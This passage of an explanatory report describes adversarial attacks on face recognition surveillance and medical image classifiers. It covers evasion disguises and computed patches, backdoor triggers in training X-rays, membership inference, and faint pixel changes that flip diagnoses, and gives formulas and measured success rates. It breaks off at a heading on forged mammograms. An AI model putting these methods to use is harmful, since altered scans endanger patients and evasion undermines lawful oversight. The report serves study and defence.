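# Attacks on image classifiers and leaks of their training data in face recognition surveillance and medical imaging

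## How the two kinds of classifier work and where they can be attacked

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), on example pictures until its answers agree with the labels people gave those examples. Police forces use these networks to look for wanted people in crowds, and hospitals use them to look for disease in X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. Because both kinds learn from examples, an attacker can target either by altering the picture to be classified, corrupting the training examples, or querying the trained network to find out whose pictures it was trained on.

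Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Its terms vary between communities, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy, AI 100-2, to standardize them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

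### One face through a surveillance system

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of enrolled faces. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a railway pilot, staff are to build the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. The watchlist typically holds between several hundred and a few thousand entries, nearly all of them custody photographs. The camera may sit on a police van or a lamppost, according to a UK government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*. Computer Weekly reported that London's Metropolitan Police plan to fix cameras to street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and to monitor them remotely.

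Suppose a woman walks towards such a camera. The software can use her face only inside the zone of recognition, the space where focus, light and resolution are good enough. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022). *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps that follow. Detection scans the frame for faces and draws a box around hers. Alignment finds her eyes, nose and mouth and produces a straight, frontal view. Feature extraction converts that view into a face template (also called an embedding), a list of numbers that represents her face. Matching then compares her template with those on the watchlist.

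A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If p is the passer-by's template and w is a template from the watchlist, then

s(p, w) = (p · w) / (‖p‖ ‖w‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a face with one stored face, while a surveillance system compares everyone who walks past with every entry on the watchlist. A score above a threshold, which the operators can adjust, raises an alert. If no score is high enough, the system blurs the woman's face and immediately deletes her biometric data, according to the government guide.

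An alert goes to an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. British Transport Police forbid any action on an alert alone. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that officers briefly questioned a man after an alert in Victoria and let him go, and that the police later said the match concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Officers check only alerts, so nobody sees a picture when the software misses a wanted face.

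### One chest X-ray through a hospital

In a hospital, a radiographer has the patient hold still between an X-ray tube and a detector, which records how much radiation gets through the body at each point. The scanner's software turns the readings into a greyscale image and saves it in a file with the patient's name, the date and the exposure settings. The file travels over the hospital network to the image archive, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). From there a copy goes to the classifier, which may run on the hospital's own machines or on a cloud provider's. Some hospitals choose the cloud to save on equipment, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

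The classifier rescales the image to the size it requires and returns a probability for each finding on its list, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.04 for a collapsed lung. Here too somebody has chosen a threshold, and a score above it may put a mark on the image or move the patient up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist then reads the image and writes the report. She usually reads the unflagged images as well, so she still sees any image in which the software missed a finding, though perhaps later and with less suspicion.

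### Fixed labels and unfamiliar faces

The X-ray classifier chooses among labels that its developers fixed before training. A network with fourteen findings on its list has fourteen outputs, and a fifteenth disease cannot come out of it however plainly it shows on the film. (Chang and colleagues separate this task, classification, from detection, which locates a suspicious region, and from segmentation, which marks out its pixels.)

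Face recognition cannot work quite like that, because most people on future watchlists will not have been in the training data. Developers still usually train the network as a classifier. They show it many photographs of each of several thousand people, or far more, and adjust the parameters until it names the right person. To do this well, the network has to place photographs of the same person close together in its last internal layer and photographs of different people far apart. The developers then remove the part that names people and use the numbers from the last internal layer as the template. The network can compute a template for a new face without further training.

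A face recognition system therefore depends on two easily confused collections of photographs. The training photographs shaped the model's parameters. Enrolling photographs on a watchlist does not change those parameters, so a man whose custody picture is on the watchlist has normally contributed nothing to the model. The College of Policing notes that the templates made from enrolled photographs are proprietary to each algorithm, and that a force that changes its algorithm must generate new ones from the original images.

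### Errors, and how to count them

A false negative is a miss, such as a wanted man who walks by without an alert or a case of pneumonia that scores below the threshold. A false positive is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Doctors describe the same trade-off using sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

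The College of Policing gives a simplified example. If ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and nine set off a correct alert, the true recognition rate is 90 per cent. If one person in every thousand who pass sets off an alert without being on the list, the false alert rate is 0.1 per cent. Even with rates this good, most alerts can be wrong. If 50,000 people pass and ten of them are on the watchlist, the system produces nine correct alerts and about fifty wrong ones. A 2018 British police trial cited by Petrelli and colleagues had a similar result, with eight of 42 matches correct.

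The length of the watchlist matters as well. If each single comparison has a small chance f of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a passer-by compared with N entries has a chance of

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N·f

of setting off at least one false alert. Ten times as many entries should bring roughly ten times as many false alarms. A later British police study, also cited by Petrelli and colleagues, fits this fairly well, with an estimated false positive rate of 0.002 per cent for a watchlist of 1,000 and 0.017 per cent for one of 10,000.

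Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, and they usually use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. For example, the X-rays of two patients with pneumonia might score 0.9 and 0.4, and those of three patients without it might score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. However, a hospital runs its classifier at one threshold, and a classifier with a good AUC can still perform poorly at that threshold.

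### Where an attacker can act

The two paths have most of their weak points in common.

| Point of attack | Face surveillance | Chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's collection of face photographs and names | Past X-rays and their diagnostic labels |
| Enrolled photographs | Custody pictures on the watchlist | No counterpart |
| Scene before the camera | Clothing, masks, make-up, a photograph held up to the lens | The patient's body and anything on it |
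| Stored or transmitted image | The video stream; watchlist pictures in transit | The file in the archive or on the network |
| The model's answers | Scores and alerts | Probabilities and flags |
| The model file | Parameters at the developer or on the police machine | Parameters at the manufacturer, hospital or cloud provider |

Some of these points are much easier to reach than others. Anyone can walk past a street camera in a hat. The watchlist is harder to reach because British Transport Police carry the images to the system on an encrypted USB drive, wipe the system after each deployment, and link officers' mobile devices to it through a private access point. Their engineers can also call for remote support from NEC, which developed the algorithm, so people outside the force might also have access to the system. Hospital archives are reputed to be less secure. Chang and colleagues describe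 criminals exploiting known vulnerabilities in PACS software and in old operating systems, including Windows XP, that many hospitals still run.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes such openings as capabilities of the attacker and lists six. Four are control of the training data, the model, the source code and the testing data (the inputs a finished model receives). The fifth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, the label limit, is a restriction on an attacker who can add pictures to the training data but cannot choose their labels.

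None of the six attacker capabilities quite fits tampering with the enrolled photograph, though control of the testing data comes closest. The photograph is neither training data, since the network never learns from it, nor the image captured on the street. Yet someone who swaps one custody photograph for another changes whom the system looks for without altering the network. Breaking into the police computer to suppress an alert is a different kind of attack. It targets the surrounding platform, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity.

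### The attacks and their names

An evasion attack alters the input of a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, someone changes the pixels of an X-ray so slightly that a doctor sees no difference, and the classifier's verdict moves from pneumonia to normal. The method works because the attacker can treat the model's error as something to maximise. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and L for the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for

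the δ that maximises L(model(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where r is a limit that keeps the change too small to notice. Someone who can see inside the network can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel and push every pixel a little in the harmful direction. No single push amounts to much, but an image has a great many pixels and the effects add up.

Misleading a biometric camera by showing it a disguise, mask, photograph or screen is usually called a presentation attack. The simplest case is a man holding another man's photograph over his face. Vassilev and colleagues count these attacks as evasion, and their main real-world example, which involves no precise calculation, comes from the identity-checking service ID.me. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including people in masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of somebody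 else.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. For example, someone with access to a hospital's training set could relabel a few hundred pneumonias as normal. The model would learn from the false labels along with the true ones, and would then miss pneumonias in new patients. Crude poisoning like this tends to be noticed because it lowers the model's accuracy in ordinary tests.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker could add a small white square to the corner of some training X-rays and label all of those healthy. The network learns to associate the square with health. It performs as well as any other network on normal images, so a hospital that tests it on those finds nothing wrong, and it gives the false answer only when an X-ray contains the square. The attacker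 generally needs access to both the training data and the later input, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both. They consider poisoning in general difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases they give involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware scanner, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent in, and none involves faces or medical images.

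Membership inference uses a model's answers, without changing them, to work out whether a given record or person was in the training data. Suppose a developer trained a classifier only on patients from an HIV clinic, and an employer holds a job applicant's chest X-ray. If the employer can establish that this X-ray was in the training data, he learns the applicant's diagnosis. Networks tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on a picture suggests that it was in the training data. To judge what counts as unusual, an attacker may train reference models (NIST calls them shadow models), which show how a similar network behaves on data it has and has not trained on. Researchers grade these attacks by AUC too, with training records as the positive cases, but this can mislead because an attack with an AUC barely above 0.5 may still identify a handful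 of people in the training data with near certainty. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, provably limits what such an attack can achieve.

In attribute inference, the attacker uses a model to work out an undisclosed attribute of a person in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues specify that the attacker already knows part of the training record. For example, an insurer might know a woman's age and diagnosis, and that her scan was used to train a model. It could then use the model's outputs to work out whether her record lists her as a smoker.

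People often use "attribute inference" to mean reading an attribute off an image they already have, as when the insurer holds the woman's X-ray and runs a program that estimates her age or sex from the pixels. That may well invade her privacy, but it reveals nothing about anyone's training data. One test is whether the answer would change if the developer had left her record out of the training set. In a true training-data leak it would, but here it would not, because the information is in the picture. The test also exposes a weakness in some claims of attribute inference. A model may have learned that a certain shadow on the lung goes with smoking, and anyone can then use it to guess the habits of patients outside the training data. To show a leak about the people in the training data, an experiment has to show that the guesses are more accurate for them than for comparable people outside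 it.

### The parts of a threat model

Whether these attacks are a danger depends on who might try them. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access or change. Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into three types: making a system unusable (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity) and extracting private information (privacy). Chang and colleagues describe possible attackers in medicine. A patient might want a false negative to escape the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. A dishonest clinician might want to bill for unnecessary treatment. She can choose which images to submit and see the results, but she typically knows nothing about the model's parameters. In face recognition surveillance, a wanted man on a London street can control little beyond his own appearance.

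Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, they see the model's internal parameters and, under NIST's strict definition, also know the training data. With black-box access, they see only the model's answers. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test under it because a model that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand the others.

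Black-box access can be enough for an attack, especially if the attacker can query the model freely. He can submit slightly different pictures and use the changes in the scores to estimate what a white-box attacker would calculate directly. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also build a substitute model, find a picture that fools it, and try that picture on the target, since models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. But black-box attackers differ greatly in how much output they see. A clinician at a workstation may see a probability for every image she submits, while a man scanned on the street gets no score and learns at most whether an officer approached him.

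The statement should also cover what the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and defences that appear strong against standard attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, whose adaptive attacks got past thirteen published defences.

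## Disguises and painted patterns against live face recognition

A wanted man can evade a police face recognition camera if he looks different enough from his custody photograph that his similarity score falls below the system's threshold. The system does not have to mistake him for someone else. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.40 and his bare face scores 0.62, so the system raises an alert. With a patterned scarf pulled up to his eyes, he scores 0.31 and there is no alert. The scarf had to lower his score by just over 0.22, and it did not matter which facial features the drop came from.

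Write w for the enrolled template, x for the man's face, d for the disguise and f for the network that turns a picture into a template. The attacker wants

the d that makes s(f(x with d), w) as small as possible

and he succeeds as soon as the value drops below the threshold. Researchers call this dodging. Someone with a copy of a recognition network can pursue it literally, by having a program adjust a pattern again and again in whichever direction lowers the similarity. Someone who improvises with a scarf is after the same result without measuring it. A disguise can also work one step earlier, because software that finds no face in the frame never computes a template.

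Impersonation is harder than evasion, mainly because the attacker has to raise his similarity to one chosen stranger above the threshold. If he starts at 0.05, he has to gain 0.35, and only changes in the stranger's direction help him, whereas almost any large disturbance of his face lowers the similarity to his own photograph. Templates often contain 512 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.15 of zero. A random change is therefore very unlikely to bring him close to a particular person's template. Real faces are not randomly distributed, however, so some people are easier to impersonate than others. The impersonator also needs a picture of his target and, as Petrelli and colleagues point out, considerable computing knowledge to turn it into a pattern.

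An obvious way to impersonate someone is to show the camera a picture of their face. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with printed portraits lit by coloured light. The system under attack first checked whether the face was real or a spoof, then whether the picture was good enough, and finally whose face it was. The coloured light got portraits past the spoof check more than 96 per cent of the time and through the whole system 88 per cent of the time. Portraits that passed the first two checks were usually matched to the target, as one would expect, since they showed the target's face. Cao and colleagues intended the attack for unattended doors; on a busy pavement, a man holding a portrait in front of his face would attract attention.

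### From printed glasses to everyday disguises

The best-known early disguise is a pair of glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues misled face recognition with computed patterns printed on spectacle frames. To a human eye, the patterns looked like random bright colours. The team photographed people in fixed positions under ideal light. Stickers, hats, masks, infrared lamps and projectors followed, and by 2024 Wang, Zhou and colleagues had collected 40 papers in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. They list 26 works that tested attacks in the laboratory and only four that tested them on complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. Their examples of such systems are phones and phone apps.

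Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers how they would keep a camera from recognising them, without telling them how the software works. A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas. The researchers narrowed these to 50 and tried most of them on themselves in spring 2021, counting an idea as a success only if it defeated every combination of model and camera they had. The 19 successful ideas all hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while coverings for the mouth and chin did little.

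From the 19, the team developed seven disguises that volunteers could wear comfortably. Three were snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled over the face) printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a "halo hat" that flooded the face with white light and a "rainbow hat" that projected moving colours onto it. Glasses with ultraviolet lamps had worked very well in the laboratory, but they were bulky and trailed wires, so the volunteers wore a version with a few points of visible light, which worked much less well.

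In the first trial, 14 white participants walked past three cameras. One faced them at a gate, as at passport control, another looked down from above a corridor door, and the third watched a hall from a high corner. At the gate, both open-source models recognised every bare face and more than 70 per cent of faces in most of the disguises. In the hall, the better model passed 70 per cent only for bare faces and for the halo hat with its light off. In the corridor, where ceiling spotlights made the light change at every step, it passed 70 per cent for those two and for the lined snood, although the snood was the most effective disguise in the next trial. The weaker model did not reach 70 per cent in the corridor even with bare faces. Poor camera placement thus hindered recognition about as much as a disguise did.

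The second trial used only the gate, where recognition works best, and 39 people, whom the researchers described as white (22), brown (nine, all from India) or black (eight, all from Nigeria). They ran every video through 54 combinations of six recognition models with various face detectors and distance measures, and gave each video the name that came up in most of its frames. In 2024 they ran the same videos through three newer models, then added 3,000 strangers to the database to make it more like a real one. The table gives the percentage of participants whom the software named correctly. The 2023 columns show results for the best of the 54 combinations for each disguise, and the 2024 columns show results for one newer model, QMagFace, with the strangers added.

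| Disguise | White, 2023 | Brown, 2023 | Black, 2023 | White, 2024 | Brown, 2024 | Black, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 88 |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 68 | 89 | 75 | 65 | 100 | 75 |
| Glasses, lit | 59 | 89 | 62 | 57 | 100 | 75 |
| Halo hat, lit | 55 | 78 | 75 | 24 | 89 | 75 |
| Snood, crosses | 48 | 56 | 50 | 68 | 75 | 75 |
| Goggles | 40 | 44 | 43 | 24 | 11 | 12 |
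| Snood, blobs | 33 | 33 | 25 | 30 | 75 | 38 |
| Snood, lines | 18 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 12 |

The 2023 columns make the software look better than it would perform in use, because an operator has to choose one combination and keep it. The tenth-best combination missed about a quarter of white and black participants who wore no disguise, and several combinations scored zero against the snoods.

The differences between ethnic groups should be read with caution because only eight participants were black, so a rate of 88 per cent means that the software missed one person. Petrelli and colleagues say that the halo hat made black participants easier to recognise by lighting up their features, but in their own figures the software recognised 75 per cent of them with the light on and 88 per cent with it off. Only the rainbow hat fits the claim, and its rise from 62 to 75 per cent when lit is also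 a difference of one person. The finding that light projected on the face hid white participants better than the others is more solid, since it holds for both hats and for 22 people.

The 2024 results are the most instructive, in my reading of the table's left and right halves together.

With only the 39 participants in the database, QMagFace identified 95 per cent of white participants in the crossed snood, 71 per cent in the blobs and 62 per cent in the lines, which looked like a large improvement on 2023. Adding 3,000 strangers to the database cut those figures to 68, 30 and 20 per cent, but barely affected the results for bare faces. The extra entries cannot have changed how closely anyone matched their own photograph, so other people's templates must have scored higher than the right one. In those cases, a police system that showed an officer only the closest match would show the wrong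 photograph. Watchlists commonly have a few thousand entries.

Disguises also concentrated the errors on particular people. In the 2023 trial, the software mistook white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times across all the disguises. If a man like him were on a watchlist, strangers wearing scarves could trigger false alerts for him.

### The dispute with earlier laboratory work

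Several of these results contradict published ones. Other researchers had deceived face recognition with synthetic make-up, another person's face projected onto the wearer's, and a mask showing a false nose and mouth. When Petrelli and colleagues tested similar disguises in their laboratory, two of their three make-up designs failed, as did the projected face and the mask. They infer that the earlier disguises worked because of the computed patterns on them, not because of the make-up or mask itself. They also object to the usual tests, which use frontal photographs of a seated person with the disguise added digitally.

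The second objection is the stronger one, and the hall and corridor results support it. The failed copies are weaker evidence, because a mask without the computed pattern is a different disguise, and its failure shows only that not every mask works. Also, one of the designers' make-up patterns, a set of geometric shapes, did work without any computation.

### Painted faces in simulation and in life

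In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) directly tested computed patterns on real faces. They looked for stripes or chevrons that would hide anyone who painted them on, without the need for a personal design. A program laid the pattern over photographs of 1,680 people and adjusted its width, angle and colours step by step to lower the cosine similarity between the painted and the unpainted face. The researchers then tested the best patterns on ten recognition models. Seven were convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of a picture, and three were transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of the picture to one another.

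To test the patterns, they first had an image generator, GPT-5.2, paint them realistically onto 92 photographs. Then they took 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers, with and without the painted patterns, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows the percentage of picture pairs that the models recognised as the same person, averaged from the published figures for each type of network.

| Pattern | Convolutional, simulated | Convolutional, real paint | Transformer, simulated | Transformer, real paint |
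|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Random | 86 | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| Best chevron | 17 | 75 | 48 | 93 |

The simulation suggested that the best chevron would defeat most convolutional networks most of the time. On real faces, it made convolutional networks miss about a quarter of their matches and transformers about one in fifteen. The simulation correctly ranked the chevron ahead of the random design, so it is useful for comparing patterns, but it gives very little indication of how well any of them will work on a street.

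Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked at the similarity scores to find out why. The paint had lowered them considerably, but often not far enough to cross the threshold. In the earlier example, a man whose score dropped from 0.62 to 0.45 would still be matched. The photographs were also easy to match because they were sharp and evenly lit, and all the pictures of each person were taken on the same day. A custody photograph may be years old, so a wanted man may start with a lower score, which would make it easier for paint to bring him below the threshold. The study did not test this.

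The advantage of transformers is also an average. Two of the convolutional networks recognised 95 and 97 per cent of the chevron pairs on real faces, better than any transformer, while two versions of an older convolutional network, FaceNet, recognised only 55 and 49 per cent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually hide a person better than their paint, which they see as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

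### Patterns that carry over to other models

A person on the street has no copy of the police model, so whoever designs their pattern has to use an open model instead and hope that the pattern also works against the police one. Researchers call this transfer. It occurred in simulations by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, where a chevron designed against FaceNet cut the accuracy of a transformer called TransFace to 36 per cent, while a chevron designed against TransFace itself cut it only to 47 per cent.

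Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested whether a patch designed against one model would also fool another when the wearer was moving. They designed a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores from roughly 10,000 queries to one open model, ArcFace. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of the video frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92 to 99 per cent.

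The patch worked better on FaceNet, which it was not made for, than on the model it was made for, in good part because FaceNet is easy to disrupt. In control tests on digital photographs, pasting a piece of a stranger's forehead over the same spot, with no optimisation, made FaceNet fail 68 per cent of the time and ArcFace 6 per cent. Strong results against FaceNet therefore deserve some discount in every study, including those by Petrelli and colleagues and Borsukiewicz and colleagues, which also used it.

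### What the camera does to a pattern

A computed pattern exploits how a network responds to fine detail, so that detail has to survive printing and filming. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, list limited printer resolution, camera sensor noise, changes of light and perspective distortion as sources of loss. A flat design bends around a cheek or forehead and looks squashed from above. Light changes the colours that reach the sensor, and distance removes detail. On a face 40 pixels wide in the frame, a stripe one-sixteenth as wide as the face covers two and a half pixels and blurs into its neighbours. Designers optimise a pattern over many simulated angles, sizes and lighting conditions at once, but no simulation includes every condition found on a street.

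The same conditions also make recognition harder. On a ceiling-mounted camera, the man in the example might score 0.47 with a bare face instead of 0.62, so even a blurred pattern that lowers his score by 0.08 would hide him. Poor viewing conditions therefore weaken the pattern but also reduce how far it must lower the score, and only an on-site test can show which effect is larger.

Repeated frames favour the operator. A man in view for ten seconds may give the software dozens of pictures, and if it checks each one, a single score above the threshold triggers an alert. Suppose a patch hides him in 65 per cent of frames, about what Kaznacheev and colleagues measured on ArcFace. If frames failed independently, his chance of getting through ten of them would be 0.65 to the tenth power, a little over 1 per cent. Real frames resemble one another, so his true chance is higher, but still likely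 to be well below 65 per cent. Petrelli and colleagues' majority vote gives him a better chance, since he escapes if the right name loses the count. Of the success rates per frame, per photograph and per person walking past, only the last therefore measures how often a wanted man would escape detection.

### Clothing and matching across cameras

Patterned clothing targets person detectors, programs that look for human bodies rather than faces. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in 2019 that a printed patch could keep such a program from detecting a person. A patch covers only a small part of the body and stops working when the wearer turns, so later designers spread patterns over whole garments. *AdvTiles* (2026) continues this work with a pattern of small computed tiles that resembles ordinary camouflage. These patterns should not affect a system that searches directly for faces, because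 clothing leaves the face unchanged. They matter when software finds a body before looking for its face, or tracks people by their bodies.

Re-identification software matches a person seen by one camera with pictures from other cameras, with or without a name. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a paper supported by Bedfordshire Police, traces physical attacks on re-identification to AdvPattern, a method for printing patches that let the wearer evade a search or pass for a chosen target. Evasion poses an extra problem here because two street cameras on the same afternoon both show the wearer in his disguise, while a watchlist photograph shows him without it. A striking pattern could then help the software link the two street pictures, unless the pattern looks different from each angle.

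### Tests on commercial products

Almost all the figures so far come from open models that researchers ran on their own computers. Petrelli and colleagues chose this setup to keep their volunteers' faces off company servers. They filmed with a high-quality streaming camera because they could not connect a closed CCTV system to their software.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without access to its internal workings. They designed patterns against three open models at once, to improve transfer, and displayed them on a smartphone that the volunteer held near the mouth. The camera failed to identify its enrolled user in 56 per cent of trials with one version of the pattern and 48 per cent with the other. With older patterns shown on the same phone, it failed in 24 to 28 per cent, and it still recognised the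 person when the screen was black, white or random. This is good evidence that the attack transfers to a product on sale, but the test had only five volunteers, each pattern was made for one person's face, and the camera was a type used for door entry, where people stand close and look into the lens.

Ma and colleagues attacked face detection, the step before recognition, with printed patches on both cheeks. They show the patches hiding faces from four phones, a laptop, the payment app Alipay and a commercial surveillance camera of the kind used for temperature checks during the pandemic. They give example pictures for these products but no success rates. The rates they do report, as high as 97.5 per cent, come from two research models at distances of 30 to 90 centimetres, much closer than street cameras get to people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report anecdotally that several of their painted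 volunteers could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID. The researchers suspect that phones use a stricter threshold than their own tests did.

None of these studies tested a disguise against a police watchlist system. Petrelli and colleagues argue that their open models are a fair substitute, because the best of them recognised 88 to 100 per cent of bare faces, close to the 89 per cent that NEC's software achieved in a 2022 police trial on London streets. But models that do equally well on bare faces can differ widely on disguised ones. In the *Adversarial Camouflage* trial, one version of FaceNet and the largest of the other convolutional networks both recognised more than 99 per cent of pairs of bare faces. With the chevron painted on, FaceNet's rate fell to 49 per cent, while the other network's fell only to 95 per cent.

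## Altered mammograms, X-rays and CT scans

A pattern worn to fool a street camera has to work at different distances, in different light and through a lens. An attacker who can edit a hospital's image files avoids these problems because the classifier reads the files directly, so he can control the exact value of every pixel. But doctors look at the same files. He can make changes too faint for them to see, so that the software misclassifies the image but a doctor can still read it correctly. Or he can change the anatomy shown, so that a tumour appears or disappears for anyone who looks at the image.

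### Changes too small to see

Researchers usually define "too faint" by a limit, ε, on how much brighter or darker any pixel may become. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 steps, ε = 2/255 permits a change of two steps, which nobody would notice on a screen.

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how such tiny changes can overturn a verdict. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results along with a constant b:

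z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then turns the score z into a probability. An attacker who wants a lower score darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the picture measures 224 × 224 pixels and the mean absolute weight is 0.005. There are 50,176 pixels, so the absolute weights add up to about 251, and with ε = 2/255 the score can move by about 1.97. An X-ray that scored 1.5, a probability of 0.82 for pneumonia, falls to about −0.47, a probability of 0.39. If the hospital flags everything above 0.5, the flag disappears. (Pixels that are already pure black cannot get darker, so the true shift would be somewhat smaller.)

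Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.005 and the noise raises or lowers each pixel by 2/255 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.009. The calculated change moves the score 224 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. A hospital that tests its classifier against ordinary scanner noise therefore learns very little about how the classifier would perform against an attacker.

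Real networks are not linear, but small changes to an image can still fool them. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews two explanations. Goodfellow and others proposed that networks behave almost linearly over small changes. Ilyas and others proposed instead that networks rely on faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the labels in the training data. An attacker can't find the best change in one step, as he could with a linear model. The standard attack in laboratory tests, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps. After each one, the attacker pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the limit and recalculates the direction of the next step.

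### Tests on eye, chest and skin images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers they had trained on public images. The first looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the second for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third for melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. One attack changed each pixel by at most 0.02. Another used a visible patch, a computed pattern that can be placed over part of any picture to fool the classifier. As a control, they pasted in a piece of an ordinary image that the classifier had labelled with high confidence.

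For the black-box tests, they computed the attacks on a separately trained substitute network of the same design. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint change, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint change, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
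| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The black-box attacker here was fairly well informed, because he knew the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues think this is realistic because most published medical classifiers are adapted from one of a few ready-made networks. Technicians also take medical images in standard positions and at standard exposures, which helps an attacker because the pattern doesn't have to work under the changing light and angles that spoil one painted on a face.

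On chest X-rays with an ordinary patch, used as a control, the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, yet its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Both can be true only because healthy X-rays greatly outnumbered those showing collapsed lungs, so the classifier could lose nearly all its ability to tell them apart and still be right about most patients. Simply covering part of the picture therefore did serious damage, without any computation. The computed patch did more damage, making the classifier get nearly every image wrong.

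A doctor who looks at one of the faintly changed X-rays still sees the collapsed lung. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that such attacks may be easy for an expert to catch, because the software's answer does not fit the image. That is true if an expert compares the two, but if the software only sorts the radiologist's queue, the patient waits longer and nobody knows why. Some software also works without a clinician's input, such as a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to be sold in April 2018.

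Newer medical models, usually called vision-language models, take an image and a question in ordinary words and reply in words. Hanif (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, found that a single faint change to an image could manipulate a model's answers to many different questions, so an attacker who alters a scan in advance does not need to know what a doctor will ask about it. One altered file could therefore mislead several users who want different things from it. Developers also tend to build many products on the same foundation model, a large general model that they adapt to particular tasks. If its parameters are public, attackers can use them to compute their changes, though whether those changes also work on the finished products needs separate testing. The doctor's own view of the scan remains as good a check as before, provided she still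 looks at the scan and does not rely only on the model's report.

### Forged mammograms

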